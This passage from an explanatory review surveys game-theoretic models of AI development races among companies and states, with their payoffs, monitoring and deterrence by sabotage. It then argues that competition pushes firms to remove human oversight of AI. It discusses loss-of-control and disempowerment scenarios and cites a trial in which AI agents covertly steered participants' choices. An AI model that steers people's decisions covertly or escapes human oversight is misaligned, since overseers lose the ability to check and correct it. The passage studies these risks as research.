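One company's restraint achieves only 27% of what the common rule does. When it cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, which is still far too fast. If one company slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down when the prize is large compared with what every surviving company keeps, but they speed up when it is small. Gan's 27% figure assumes that the restrained company keeps to its pace whatever the others do. It might achieve more by offering to slow down only if they do, which is the kind of offer that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

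The common rule also looks less practical than you would expect from the headline figures. A research share of 0.06% nearly halts research at first, and research picks up again only because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the companies or the public would tolerate no more than a one-year delay, the best rule leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

Most of the inputs are judgments. The AI Futures Project's worked example supplies the 75%, the 18 months, the number of companies and a figure for how much a strict safety regime would help. Gan assumes the rate at which computing power grows, the 5% of it that goes to safety, and a prize worth half of the industry's final value. Gan sets the productivity of safety research, like the strength of the contest, so that the model reproduces the chosen targets. This productivity is the input that matters most. If time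 spent on safety research added no knowledge, delay would only lengthen the exposure, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Because the model assumes that delay improves safety, its results can't be evidence that delay does so.

The calibration fails in some plausible cases. When the period at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes companies choose a 50% research share. The danger is then so concentrated that a company can reduce its exposure by going faster. The calibration also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because the companies would choose a share above 50% even without a prize for speed.

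Changing the model's assumptions changes the estimated chance of catastrophe, but the chance remains lower under a common rule than under racing. With a nine-month period and the strength of the contest left unchanged, the chance is 77% under racing and 9.8% under a common rule. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. If every company must spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the chance is 53.6% under racing and 4.1% under the common rule.

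### When a larger catastrophe does not deter racing

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a greater hazard makes pacing more likely. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, which is worth *V* to the first and almost nothing to the second. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the system is aligned. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*, whoever caused it. If the second player gets nothing at all, the payoffs are:

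- for deploying first, π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*;
- for letting the rival deploy first, −(1 − π)*D*.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *V* is larger than *I*/π, however large *D* is.

Let π be ½, *I* be 1, *V* be 6 and *D* be 10. Deploying first is worth 3 − 5 − 1 = −3 and letting the rival deploy first is worth −5, so each player tries to be first. Both would be better off if neither deployed, which is worth 0. Deploying first is better than letting the rival do so when *V* is above 2, but it is better than no deployment only when *V* is above 12. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". If *D* rises to 100, the upper threshold rises to 102 but the lower one stays at 2, so a worse catastrophe lowers the expected value of deploying without making either player less willing to deploy.

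Tan's result differs from Fudenberg and Koh's because Tan assumes that if one player waits, its rival deploys anyway, at the same moment and with the same risk. Waiting therefore changes who wins without changing the danger. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, a player would choose the 0 from waiting over the −3 from deploying, and a larger *D* would deter it from deploying at higher values of *V*.

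The size of the catastrophe, *D*, matters again once waiting changes the probability of catastrophe, even if the rival does not give up. Suppose that when one player waits, the other takes longer and deploys a system that is aligned with probability 0.7. If *D* is 10, waiting is worth −0.3 × 10 = −3, the same as deploying first. If *D* is 20, waiting is worth −6 and deploying first is worth −8, so the player waits.

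A larger *D* can also give a player a stronger reason to deploy first, if it believes that its own system is more likely to be aligned than its rival's. Tan calls this incentive a "saviour premium" and interprets statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of it. When both players believe their own system is the safer one, fear of a catastrophe makes both hurry to deploy.

Tan defends the assumption on the grounds that the model describes a race already under way, in which a rival's acceleration is the default. This is reasonable for a company only weeks ahead, because the others would soon reach the same point if it stopped, but less reasonable as a description of what rivals would do after seeing the leader stop. Tan's result is best read as a conditional claim that a developer will not hold back, however large the shared hazard, if nothing it does will affect its rivals.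 Neither model can establish whether rivals would in fact respond, which is an empirical question.

### Short races and long races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whatever has worked well for others instead of calculating their best strategy. Developers in a population of 100 meet in pairs and race for *W* rounds. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, at some cost, or skips them and moves *s* times as fast. Every round brings some income from products already on the market, and finishing first brings a large prize. A developer that always skips precautions loses everything with probability *p*.

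Some developers always act safely, some always act unsafely, and others start safely and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. This last strategy, reciprocity, often sustains cooperation in repeated games because it rewards opponents who cooperate and punishes those who don't.

In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the income along the way. If *s* is 1.5 and *p* is 0.6, the average payoffs per round to the developer on the left, as a fraction of the prize money per round, are roughly:

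| | Opponent is safe | Opponent is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so unsafe behavior spreads. Developers are collectively better off being safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 0.33 here, but safe behavior spreads by imitation only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 0.78 here. Between these values, unsafe behavior spreads even though developers would be better off if they were all safe. This range is wider when more than two developers compete in each race, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

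Reciprocity doesn't help in a short race. The reciprocal developer develops safely in the first round and falls behind an opponent that doesn't. Copying the opponent from then on only matches its speed, so the reciprocal developer never catches up and loses the prize.

In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize. Against an unsafe rival, a reciprocal developer loses a little in the first round and nothing afterward, while two reciprocal developers stay safe throughout. Safe and reciprocal strategies take over the population at the same *p* of 0.6 that favored unsafe ones in the short race. An earlier version of the paper, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), reports that reciprocity is especially useful when outsiders seldom catch unsafe developers, because an always-safe developer is then at a disadvantage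 in every round and a reciprocal one only in the first.

Developers' beliefs about the length of the race could therefore affect their behaviour. Han and colleagues warn that advertising artificial general intelligence as imminent might speed up the race and lead developers to take fewer precautions. The effect of reciprocity is less certain. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), which models a similar race, finds that adding a reciprocal strategy does not make the outcome safer. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds developers that start unsafe and then copy their opponents.

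The evolutionary approach fits ordinary accidents better than loss of control. In the main version of this model, a "disaster" is a setback for the developer that skipped precautions, and the others carry on and learn from the result. Han and colleagues find that the results for short races hold when competitors share the damage, but developers can still imitate what worked only if some of them survive to see it. The model also leaves out harm to the public, which explains one of the stranger recommendations drawn from it, that regulators should encourage more risk-taking in some long races because developers gain more from faster innovation than they lose from accidents.

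### When information makes a race safer

In the Armstrong model, developers were safest when they knew nothing about capabilities. A team that learned the size of its lead could use that knowledge only to decide how much safety it could maintain without losing that lead.

When rivals can respond to each other, the same information can also lower the risk by deterring them from racing. A firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and a rival that expects this has less reason to speed up first. This works only if the firms would rather both hold back than both race. In the bottom regime of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where racing is more profitable, perfect information has no effect.

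How quickly firms learn of each other's decisions also matters. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at full speed until they stop for good. The danger comes only from pushing the leading technology further, so it ends when both have stopped. At some level of danger, a firm would want to stop if it knew its rival had stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past that level, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms learn of a stop only after a long delay, the one that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps adding to the danger. In one numerical example, once the average delay exceeds 15 units of time, both firms may race forever, and disaster is certain if they do.

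Faster news can also do harm when trust is limited. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm sees about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop:

- If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, the firms can still stop together on an agreed date. Racing on to check whether the other has really stopped would take too long and be too dangerous.
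- If news takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, checking is cheap enough to be tempting. Each firm races on until it sees the other stop, so neither stops.
- If news takes less than 0.56 units, it is worth stopping first, because a willing rival will follow almost immediately.

A partial improvement in monitoring could thus destroy an agreement that worked without it. The 8% is low because the technology in the example is so dangerous that, if the race continues, a disaster happens after one unit of time on average. For a less dangerous technology, the firms would need more trust.

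What the information is about also matters. Evidence that a rival has slowed down makes it safer to slow down, while evidence that a rival is about to finish can have the opposite effect. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race as long as it shows that nobody is close to deployment. Near the end of the race, monitoring could lead the player that is behind to deploy an unsafe system before it loses everything.

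Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately. Each company's research then advances all of them equally and nobody can get ahead, so they choose the same slow pace as they would under a common rule. In practice, companies would delay some findings and keep others private, and foreign rivals would read the rest.

Even a safety warning can reveal progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish it. Publishing helps defenders prepare, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is advanced, since advanced projects produce more such findings. The rival may then start its next training run sooner.

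Suppose 60% of laboratories with such a finding are advanced, and the rival speeds up if it thinks the chance that a laboratory is advanced is above 50%. If every laboratory published, the rival would always speed up. But advanced laboratories lose more when it does, so they stay silent more often, and a warning becomes weaker evidence of progress. Suppose a laboratory gains 2 from publishing a warning. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after half of the warnings. If a government subsidy raises the gain from a warning to 3, laboratories publish more warnings, but the rival speeds up after three quarters of them.

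Ding gives OpenAI as an example of a company reacting to progress elsewhere. OpenAI reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in fluid dynamics, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough. In the model, the case for voluntary warnings holds as long as a laboratory's only reward for publishing a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would harm it too. The laboratory then publishes only if the help to defenders outweighs the danger from a faster rival. With a subsidy, it may publish for the money even when the warning makes an accident more likely.

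## Models of races between states

Rival states usually have no higher authority to enforce an agreement between them, as a government can for two companies in the same country. The remedy for a race between states therefore depends on which game they are playing. An agreement needs penalties if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt, good evidence that the rival is holding back may be enough. Researchers disagree about which game the United States and China are in.

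### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organization RAND, models a race between two countries using four numbers. Each country chooses either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one, which is faster but puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*, its gains from adopting AGI later. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If one or both accelerate, both countries lose *c*, which represents the danger of loss of control, misuse and war.

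Suppose the rival chooses the baseline strategy. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, and being first is worth *A* − *B* more than being second. The country therefore gains

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

and pays *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

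Let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 0.25, so that the gain is 2. A cost of 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma:

| *c* = 1 | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

A cost of 3 gives a stag hunt:

| *c* = 3 | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
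| **Country 1: accelerated** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Despite the report's title, the prisoner's dilemma is only one of two possible results, and Abraham and colleagues do not estimate any of the four numbers. The size of the prize alone does not determine which game results. If accelerating improves a country's odds only slightly, so that *x* is 0.4, the gain is 0.8 and even a cost of 1 gives a stag hunt.

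In both tables, a country whose rival accelerates should accelerate too, however large *c* is, because it loses *c* either way. The catastrophe in Tan's model cancels out for the same reason. This result assumes that one reckless country creates all of the danger, an assumption Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. If a second country's acceleration lowered each side's payoff by more than 2 beyond *c*, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival accelerated.

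Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, earning income from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose that *c* is 1 and that a country earns 1 per round if both are careful, 0.5 if both accelerate, 1.5 if only it accelerates and nothing if only its rival does. Each country threatens to accelerate permanently once it sees the other accelerate. Careful development is then stable as long as the chance that AGI arrives in a given round is below 50%, even though the same *A*, *B*, *x* and *c* gave a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose only once. A round is in effect the time a country takes to notice that its rival has sped up. Slow detection therefore weakens an agreement, as it did for Fudenberg and Koh's firms, and so does a belief that AGI is close.

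### How a state's position affects its risk-taking

The countries in the RAND model are equals, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which one state starts ahead, to find when each will deploy a dangerous technology before learning to use it safely. Both states learn over time, partly by luck, and can reach three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can wait or deploy any version of the technology it knows how to build. Its most capable version is the most likely to win the race but also the most likely to cause a disaster. Less capable versions are safer because the state understands them better. At the top level of knowledge, the technology always works and never causes a disaster. Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −*e* if it loses, and −1 if either state causes a disaster, where *e* is enmity, as in the Armstrong model, and is always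 less than 1.

This trade-off between safety and performance can make a state that is behind especially dangerous. In one of their examples, a state runs an 11% risk of disaster if it deploys the best version it knows how to build, but only a 1% risk if it deploys a version one level lower. A trailing state at the lowest level has no lower version to deploy, so it must accept the 11% risk. If it catches up with a leader at the second level, it can get the same performance with a 1% risk.

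Whether the laggard takes the gamble depends on how much it minds losing and how well its inferior technology works. A hostile and fairly capable laggard deploys early, and the leader may then take more risk too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. The race is safer in this case if the two states are tied than if one is ahead. A laggard that is less hostile, or too weak to win even by cutting corners, waits, and the danger rises if it catches up.

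In the Armstrong model with public information, a narrower lead always means less safety. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a wider lead can sometimes increase the danger, which complicates the case for holding a rival back, for example by restricting its access to advanced chips. Restrictions could lower the risk if they left the rival unable to compete, but raise it if they left the rival behind but still capable of winning. Stafford and colleagues warn against choosing a policy on this basis alone. They suggest reducing enmity, which never increases the danger in their model.

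Making the technology safer can also raise the overall risk. In another of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their best versions immediately if the risk of each attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can wait. Above 20%, both can wait, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy the safer version. Research that cut the risk of an attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall risk, because both states would start making attempts that they had avoided. Cutting the risk of an attempt nearly to zero would still reduce the overall risk.

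The model fits misaligned AI less well than it fits a weapon that malfunctions. It assumes that states know how risky each version is and can eventually learn to remove the risk. If a state cannot verify that its AI is aligned, it may be unable to tell whether it has removed the risk.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how bad loss of control must be before a leader and a laggard would each pause. The prize is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both states. A state that pauses takes full precautions. A safe win is worth 1, and in the harshest version of the model a safe loss is worth 0. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which a small lead matters a lot. Its numbers give the harm from a catastrophe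 as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

| Stable outcome | States are level | One is well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Either both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

In the right-hand column, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 38%. When the loss from a catastrophe is between 1.4 and 3.6, the laggard races because the better odds are worth the risk, and the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway. A treaty between these two states would have to offer the laggard something. *The IAEA Solution* analyzes one such bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

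Roussel and colleagues call the pause a moratorium, but it is closer to careful development than to a ban, because even when both states pause, one of them eventually wins the race safely. If a pause meant that nobody got superintelligence, the result would also depend on how each state valued a world without it, and the model does not include that value.

### What states know about each other

Rival states may misjudge who is ahead, especially when much of the work is secret. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model of a race for a dangerous military technology, revealing the rival's capability lowers the risk if the states turn out to be far apart, but raises it if they turn out to be close, because they then have more reason to cut corners on safety.

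Whether knowing their relative positions makes states safer depends on how much a small lead matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two states are equally likely to be level or far apart, and run a 30% risk of disaster if they don't know which. If they find out, the risk becomes 45% when they are level and 5% when they are far apart. The average is 25%, so the information makes them safer. If a tiny lead decides the outcome, the risk when they are level might instead be 65%. The average would then be 35%, so they would be safer not knowing.

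Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a wide gap calms a race, while Stafford and colleagues warn about laggards. They can both be right if the gap is wide enough to make the laggard give up. The worrying case is a hostile state that learns it is behind but still has a chance.

### Why racing may be against a state's own interest

Advocates of racing often argue that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, large enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this premise for the sake of argument and conclude that it makes racing self-defeating.

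If the winner of a race between states would gain an AI system able to defeat any army, the race creates a risk of war. A state that expects to lose has reason to steal the leader's work or attack its data centers before the project is finished. The rival can copy the work and keep up if the leader's security is poor, but it may decide that force is the only option left if that security is excellent. The risk of losing control is also worse, because a system that could defeat any army could also defeat its builder. Such a system would probably have to come from a very rapid jump in capability, since rivals could match or disrupt slower progress, and that would leave little time to develop new methods of control. Even if the system stayed under control, it would give the few people running it the same advantage over their own country.

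Katzke and Futerman therefore model the race as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than one in nine. This conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. A government that thought it could win, keep control and avoid a war might value racing alone at 12, and would then be in a prisoner's dilemma.

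Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, revise the payoffs in that prisoner's dilemma. They start with each state getting 3 from mutual restraint, 4 from racing alone, 2 from a mutual race and 0 from being left behind. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a lead might not bring domination. Progress may be gradual enough that a rival slightly behind can still defend itself, and a rival can steal models or sabotage data centers.

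These changes are not enough to make restraint attractive. Racing is now just as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and still better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would race. The game becomes a stag hunt only if mutual restraint is worth more than racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation has further benefits, such as joint safety research, and that extinction may be much worse than their numbers imply. Either could make restraint the better choice when the rival also holds back.

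Their argument about safety research is more persuasive than the table. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Tests also lose much of their value, because a warning is useful only to a state willing to stop. A technical solution to alignment would not prevent a war or stop a government from misusing an AI that obeyed it.

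A state's actions can also change the payoffs. A state that races because it expects its rival to do so may persuade the rival to start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that states were not in a true race to AGI, since governments were investing little in frontier systems and companies were still releasing many of their models openly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still consider it far from clear that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. If they are right, an American decision to race could lead China to start racing.

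### Why a state might race anyway

The argument that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma relies mainly on the fact that an AI that escapes human control harms the state that built it. Suppose a controlled superintelligence is worth 1 to its owner, loss of control gives both states a payoff of −20, and both get 0 if nobody builds it. A state whose rival is certain to hold back gains by building only when the chance of losing control is below 1 in 21, or about 5%. The harm from a rival's victory does not affect this threshold, because a rival that builds nothing cannot win. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt no matter how much the states fear each other.

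That fear matters again once a state is unsure what its rival will do. The next table shows how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back for holding back to be the better choice. It assumes that if both build, each is equally likely to win and the chance of losing control is the same as if only one had built.

| Cost of a rival's victory | 2% chance of losing control | 10% chance | 20% chance |
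|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Builds regardless | 45% | 20% |
| 10 | Builds regardless | 82% | 58% |
| 20 (as bad as losing control) | Builds regardless | 90% | 72% |

The bottom row is the most serious problem for the case against racing. A state that considers defeat as bad as catastrophe may agree that mutual restraint is best and still race, because it cannot be 90% sure that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman give a similar example. In it, the United States believes there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, so it builds. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the 20% to less than 10%.

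Some people would rank the outcomes differently. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. But governments do not reliably think this way. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that the Cold War attitude of "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

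A state may also doubt that the risk is real. In the 2% column, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust helps. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers, but these are opinions, and no government can check the figure by experiment. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it. A state that takes the danger seriously then faces a rival that does not. Inspections would not help, since they would only confirm that the rival was racing.

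If both states take the danger seriously, inspections could give them the confidence they lack. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This seems doubtful, because the leading developers are companies that sell their models to the public, and the same chips can run models for customers or train new ones. Inspectors would have to find out what a data center was being used for as well as where it was.

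### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States that do not trust each other could try threats instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a system called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that deters a nuclear attack. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, each state would be ready to disable any rival project that aimed at superintelligence. The state would begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers only as a last resort. If every state expected this response, none would start such a project.

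The threat of sabotage lowers the expected payoff from racing alone. In the first RAND table above, a country that accelerates alone gets 7 instead of 6. If sabotage would leave it with 3, a 25% chance of sabotage is enough to cancel the gain. A lead that promised world domination would be worth far more, so sabotage would have to be more likely or more damaging to cancel the gain. Katzke and Futerman cite the same danger of attack as a reason not to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make the threat explicit and rely on it.

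The milder forms of sabotage might not work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even states with strong cyber forces have found it hard to do severe, targeted damage, even in wartime. AI projects will also become harder targets as their security improves and their own models find and fix flaws. If sabotage and cyberattacks fail, the only remaining option is a missile strike. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. They add that either might take that risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself. But a threat that becomes credible only at that stage is a poor deterrent, because the rival has already done most of the work.

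States would also need to agree on what triggers an attack. AI capability is harder to measure than a missile arsenal, and nobody knows exactly which training run would bring superintelligence within reach. A state might bomb a data center because it wrongly believed that a secret project was inside. It might also provoke an attack because it didn't know what its rival would tolerate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that deterrence works only if all the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that a single leader who doesn't understand the threat could start a war.

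Even successful deterrence would probably be temporary, because bombing a large data center does not stop researchers from finding more efficient algorithms or manufacturers from making better chips. Over time, a state could reach the same capability with smaller facilities, or with many of them spread across the country, leaving its rivals fewer obvious targets.

Deterrence could help or hinder alignment. Each state would want AI systems that could outmaneuver the other's, and training them to do so might make them more likely to seek power. But a delay would give researchers more time to learn how to control such systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether deterrence or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. They think deterrence is most worth considering if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage appears imminent and there is still little anyone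 can do to limit the danger.

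## Why competition rewards handing decisions to AI

The race models describe each developer by its speed and its safety effort. They leave out who does the work and who makes the decisions, so they cannot show whether rivalry leads developers to delegate more to AI. The argument that it does starts from the fact that once some steps in a process are very fast, the slow ones take up almost all the time. In AI research, humans do the slow steps.

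### The bottleneck argument

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed of a process when only part of it speeds up. Let *h* be the share of a project's original working time that stays with humans, and let AI do the rest *k* times as fast. The project then runs

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

times as fast as before.

| Human share of the work | AI is 2 times faster | AI is 20 times faster | AI is 100 times faster |
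|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| None | 2 | 20 | 100 |

As AI gets faster, a company that keeps the same amount of human oversight gives up more of its possible speed. If people do 10% of the work, the company gives up about a tenth of its possible speed when AI is twice as fast as people, two thirds when AI is 20 times faster, and more than nine tenths when AI is 100 times faster.

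Because research projects follow one another, a company gains more on its rivals by removing the last human step than by removing any earlier one. Suppose a project used to take 100 days and AI works 20 times faster than people. The project now takes 24 days if people still do 20% of the work, 14.5 days if they do 10%, and 5 days if they do none. Each cut saves 9.5 days per project. But over a year, the company could finish 15, 25 or 73 projects in a row, so the first cut adds 10 projects and the second adds 48.

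*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at the testing organization Apollo Research, applies this reasoning to AI developers. It argues that companies have the most to lose by holding back when they expect an early lead to become permanent. It also cites Anthropic's figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A session that never waited would finish in about a fifth of the time. Some of that waiting doesn't slow the company down, however, since one person may be running several sessions at once.

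Delegating one step can also create a reason to delegate the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that when models began to write more of the company's code, human review became a bottleneck. An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which is a good reason to use it whatever rivals are doing.

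The argument is weaker if something other than people also slows the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will become the important bottlenecks, but it also names computing power as a limit that may matter more over time. Suppose 10% of a project's original time goes to waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up. With AI 20 times faster, handing over the last 10% of human work then raises the project's speed from 4.2 to 6.9 times the original. Without the wait, it would raise the speed from 6.9 to 20 times. A shortage of chips that causes such waits therefore reduces how much speed a project loses by keeping human judgment.

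### Why human oversight also loses value

Human review is worth the delay only if the reviewer catches mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, an effect known as approval fatigue. Experienced programmers start to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem as an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

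The human step thus becomes more of a burden and less useful, and a manager who measured both changes honestly could decide to drop it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses, rotating reviewers and practice that preserves people's skills. These all take time, so competition discourages them too. Their position paper draws heavily on older kinds of automation and does not establish how quickly people who supervise today's agents lose their skill.

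People can also approve an AI's recommendation without making a decision of their own. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers secretly assigned each participant's AI agent an option to favor. Participants chose that option 86% of the time. Some people would have made the same choice unaided, so the agents' influence was smaller than this figure suggests. Still, a signature from someone using such an agent is weak evidence of independent judgment.

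### Selection without a decision

Companies could also end up run by AI even if few managers choose it. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection operates wherever individuals differ, pass on their traits and spread at different rates. Companies meet these conditions because they delegate to AI to different degrees, copy successful rivals and grow at different speeds.

Suppose companies with a tenth of a market delegate every decision they can to AI and grow by 20% a year, while the others grow by 10%. After 25 years the delegating companies have half the market, even if no manager has changed policy. If they grow by 50% a year instead, they need only seven years. Selection alone is slow unless the advantage is large. Imitation is faster, because managers can see what is working elsewhere and copy it before their own company shrinks.

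Automated trading shows both processes. A firm that offers to buy and sell shares at posted prices loses money if it updates them too slowly, because faster traders will trade with it at the old prices. Once some firms let programs set prices within thousandths of a second, a firm that asked a person to approve each price could not compete. People still choose the strategies and set the limits, but they have handed the individual trades to programs, without anyone deciding that machines should run the stock market.

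On May 6, 2010, feedback among trading programs turned ordinary selling into a crash that wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. Prices began to recover after one important futures market automatically halted trading for five seconds, and most of the lost value returned the same day. The halt applied to every trader in that market, so nobody lost business by stopping. The AI case is harder in at least one respect, because AI systems can help design their successors, which trading programs do not do.

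Andrew Critch generalizes the point in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process is one that continues in much the same way whichever agents carry out its parts. He gives wars and economies as examples. He also tells several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or AI system is the cause. In one of them, automated companies trade more and more with each other until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

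One objection is that a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as fully and trade in the same network, and it is unclear when such a company would start using its resources against their interests. If the objection holds, competition leads to automation, but automation would be catastrophic for shareholders only if the AI were also misaligned.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence even if no AI sought power. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need them. About 60% of American economic output is paid to workers, who then spend it as consumers. If AI did the work, a government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies that kept strict human oversight would be at a competitive disadvantage, and the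 winners could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to be automated, which would make it harder to keep humans in those jobs.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organized opposition, political conflict and changes of attitude, all of which have redirected technologies before. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. This is a serious objection to the idea that a whole society must drift into powerlessness, since that would take years and many of the people who lost out could vote. The objection is weaker inside an AI company, where a few hundred people may decide what to delegate and outsiders see little of it.

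Selection that favors delegation isn't always harmful. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a research review, describes an evolutionary model of a group that must cooperate to avoid a shared loss. In the long run, the most beneficial option is to choose a pre-defined agent to act on one's behalf. But these agents' strategies are fixed in advance, so the result does not carry over to agents whose aims nobody can verify.

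### When delegating to an imperfect agent pays

People often hand decisions to agents who do not quite share their aims, such as a financial adviser who charges high fees. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when this is rational. The answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and its reach, meaning the options it can find or use that the person cannot.

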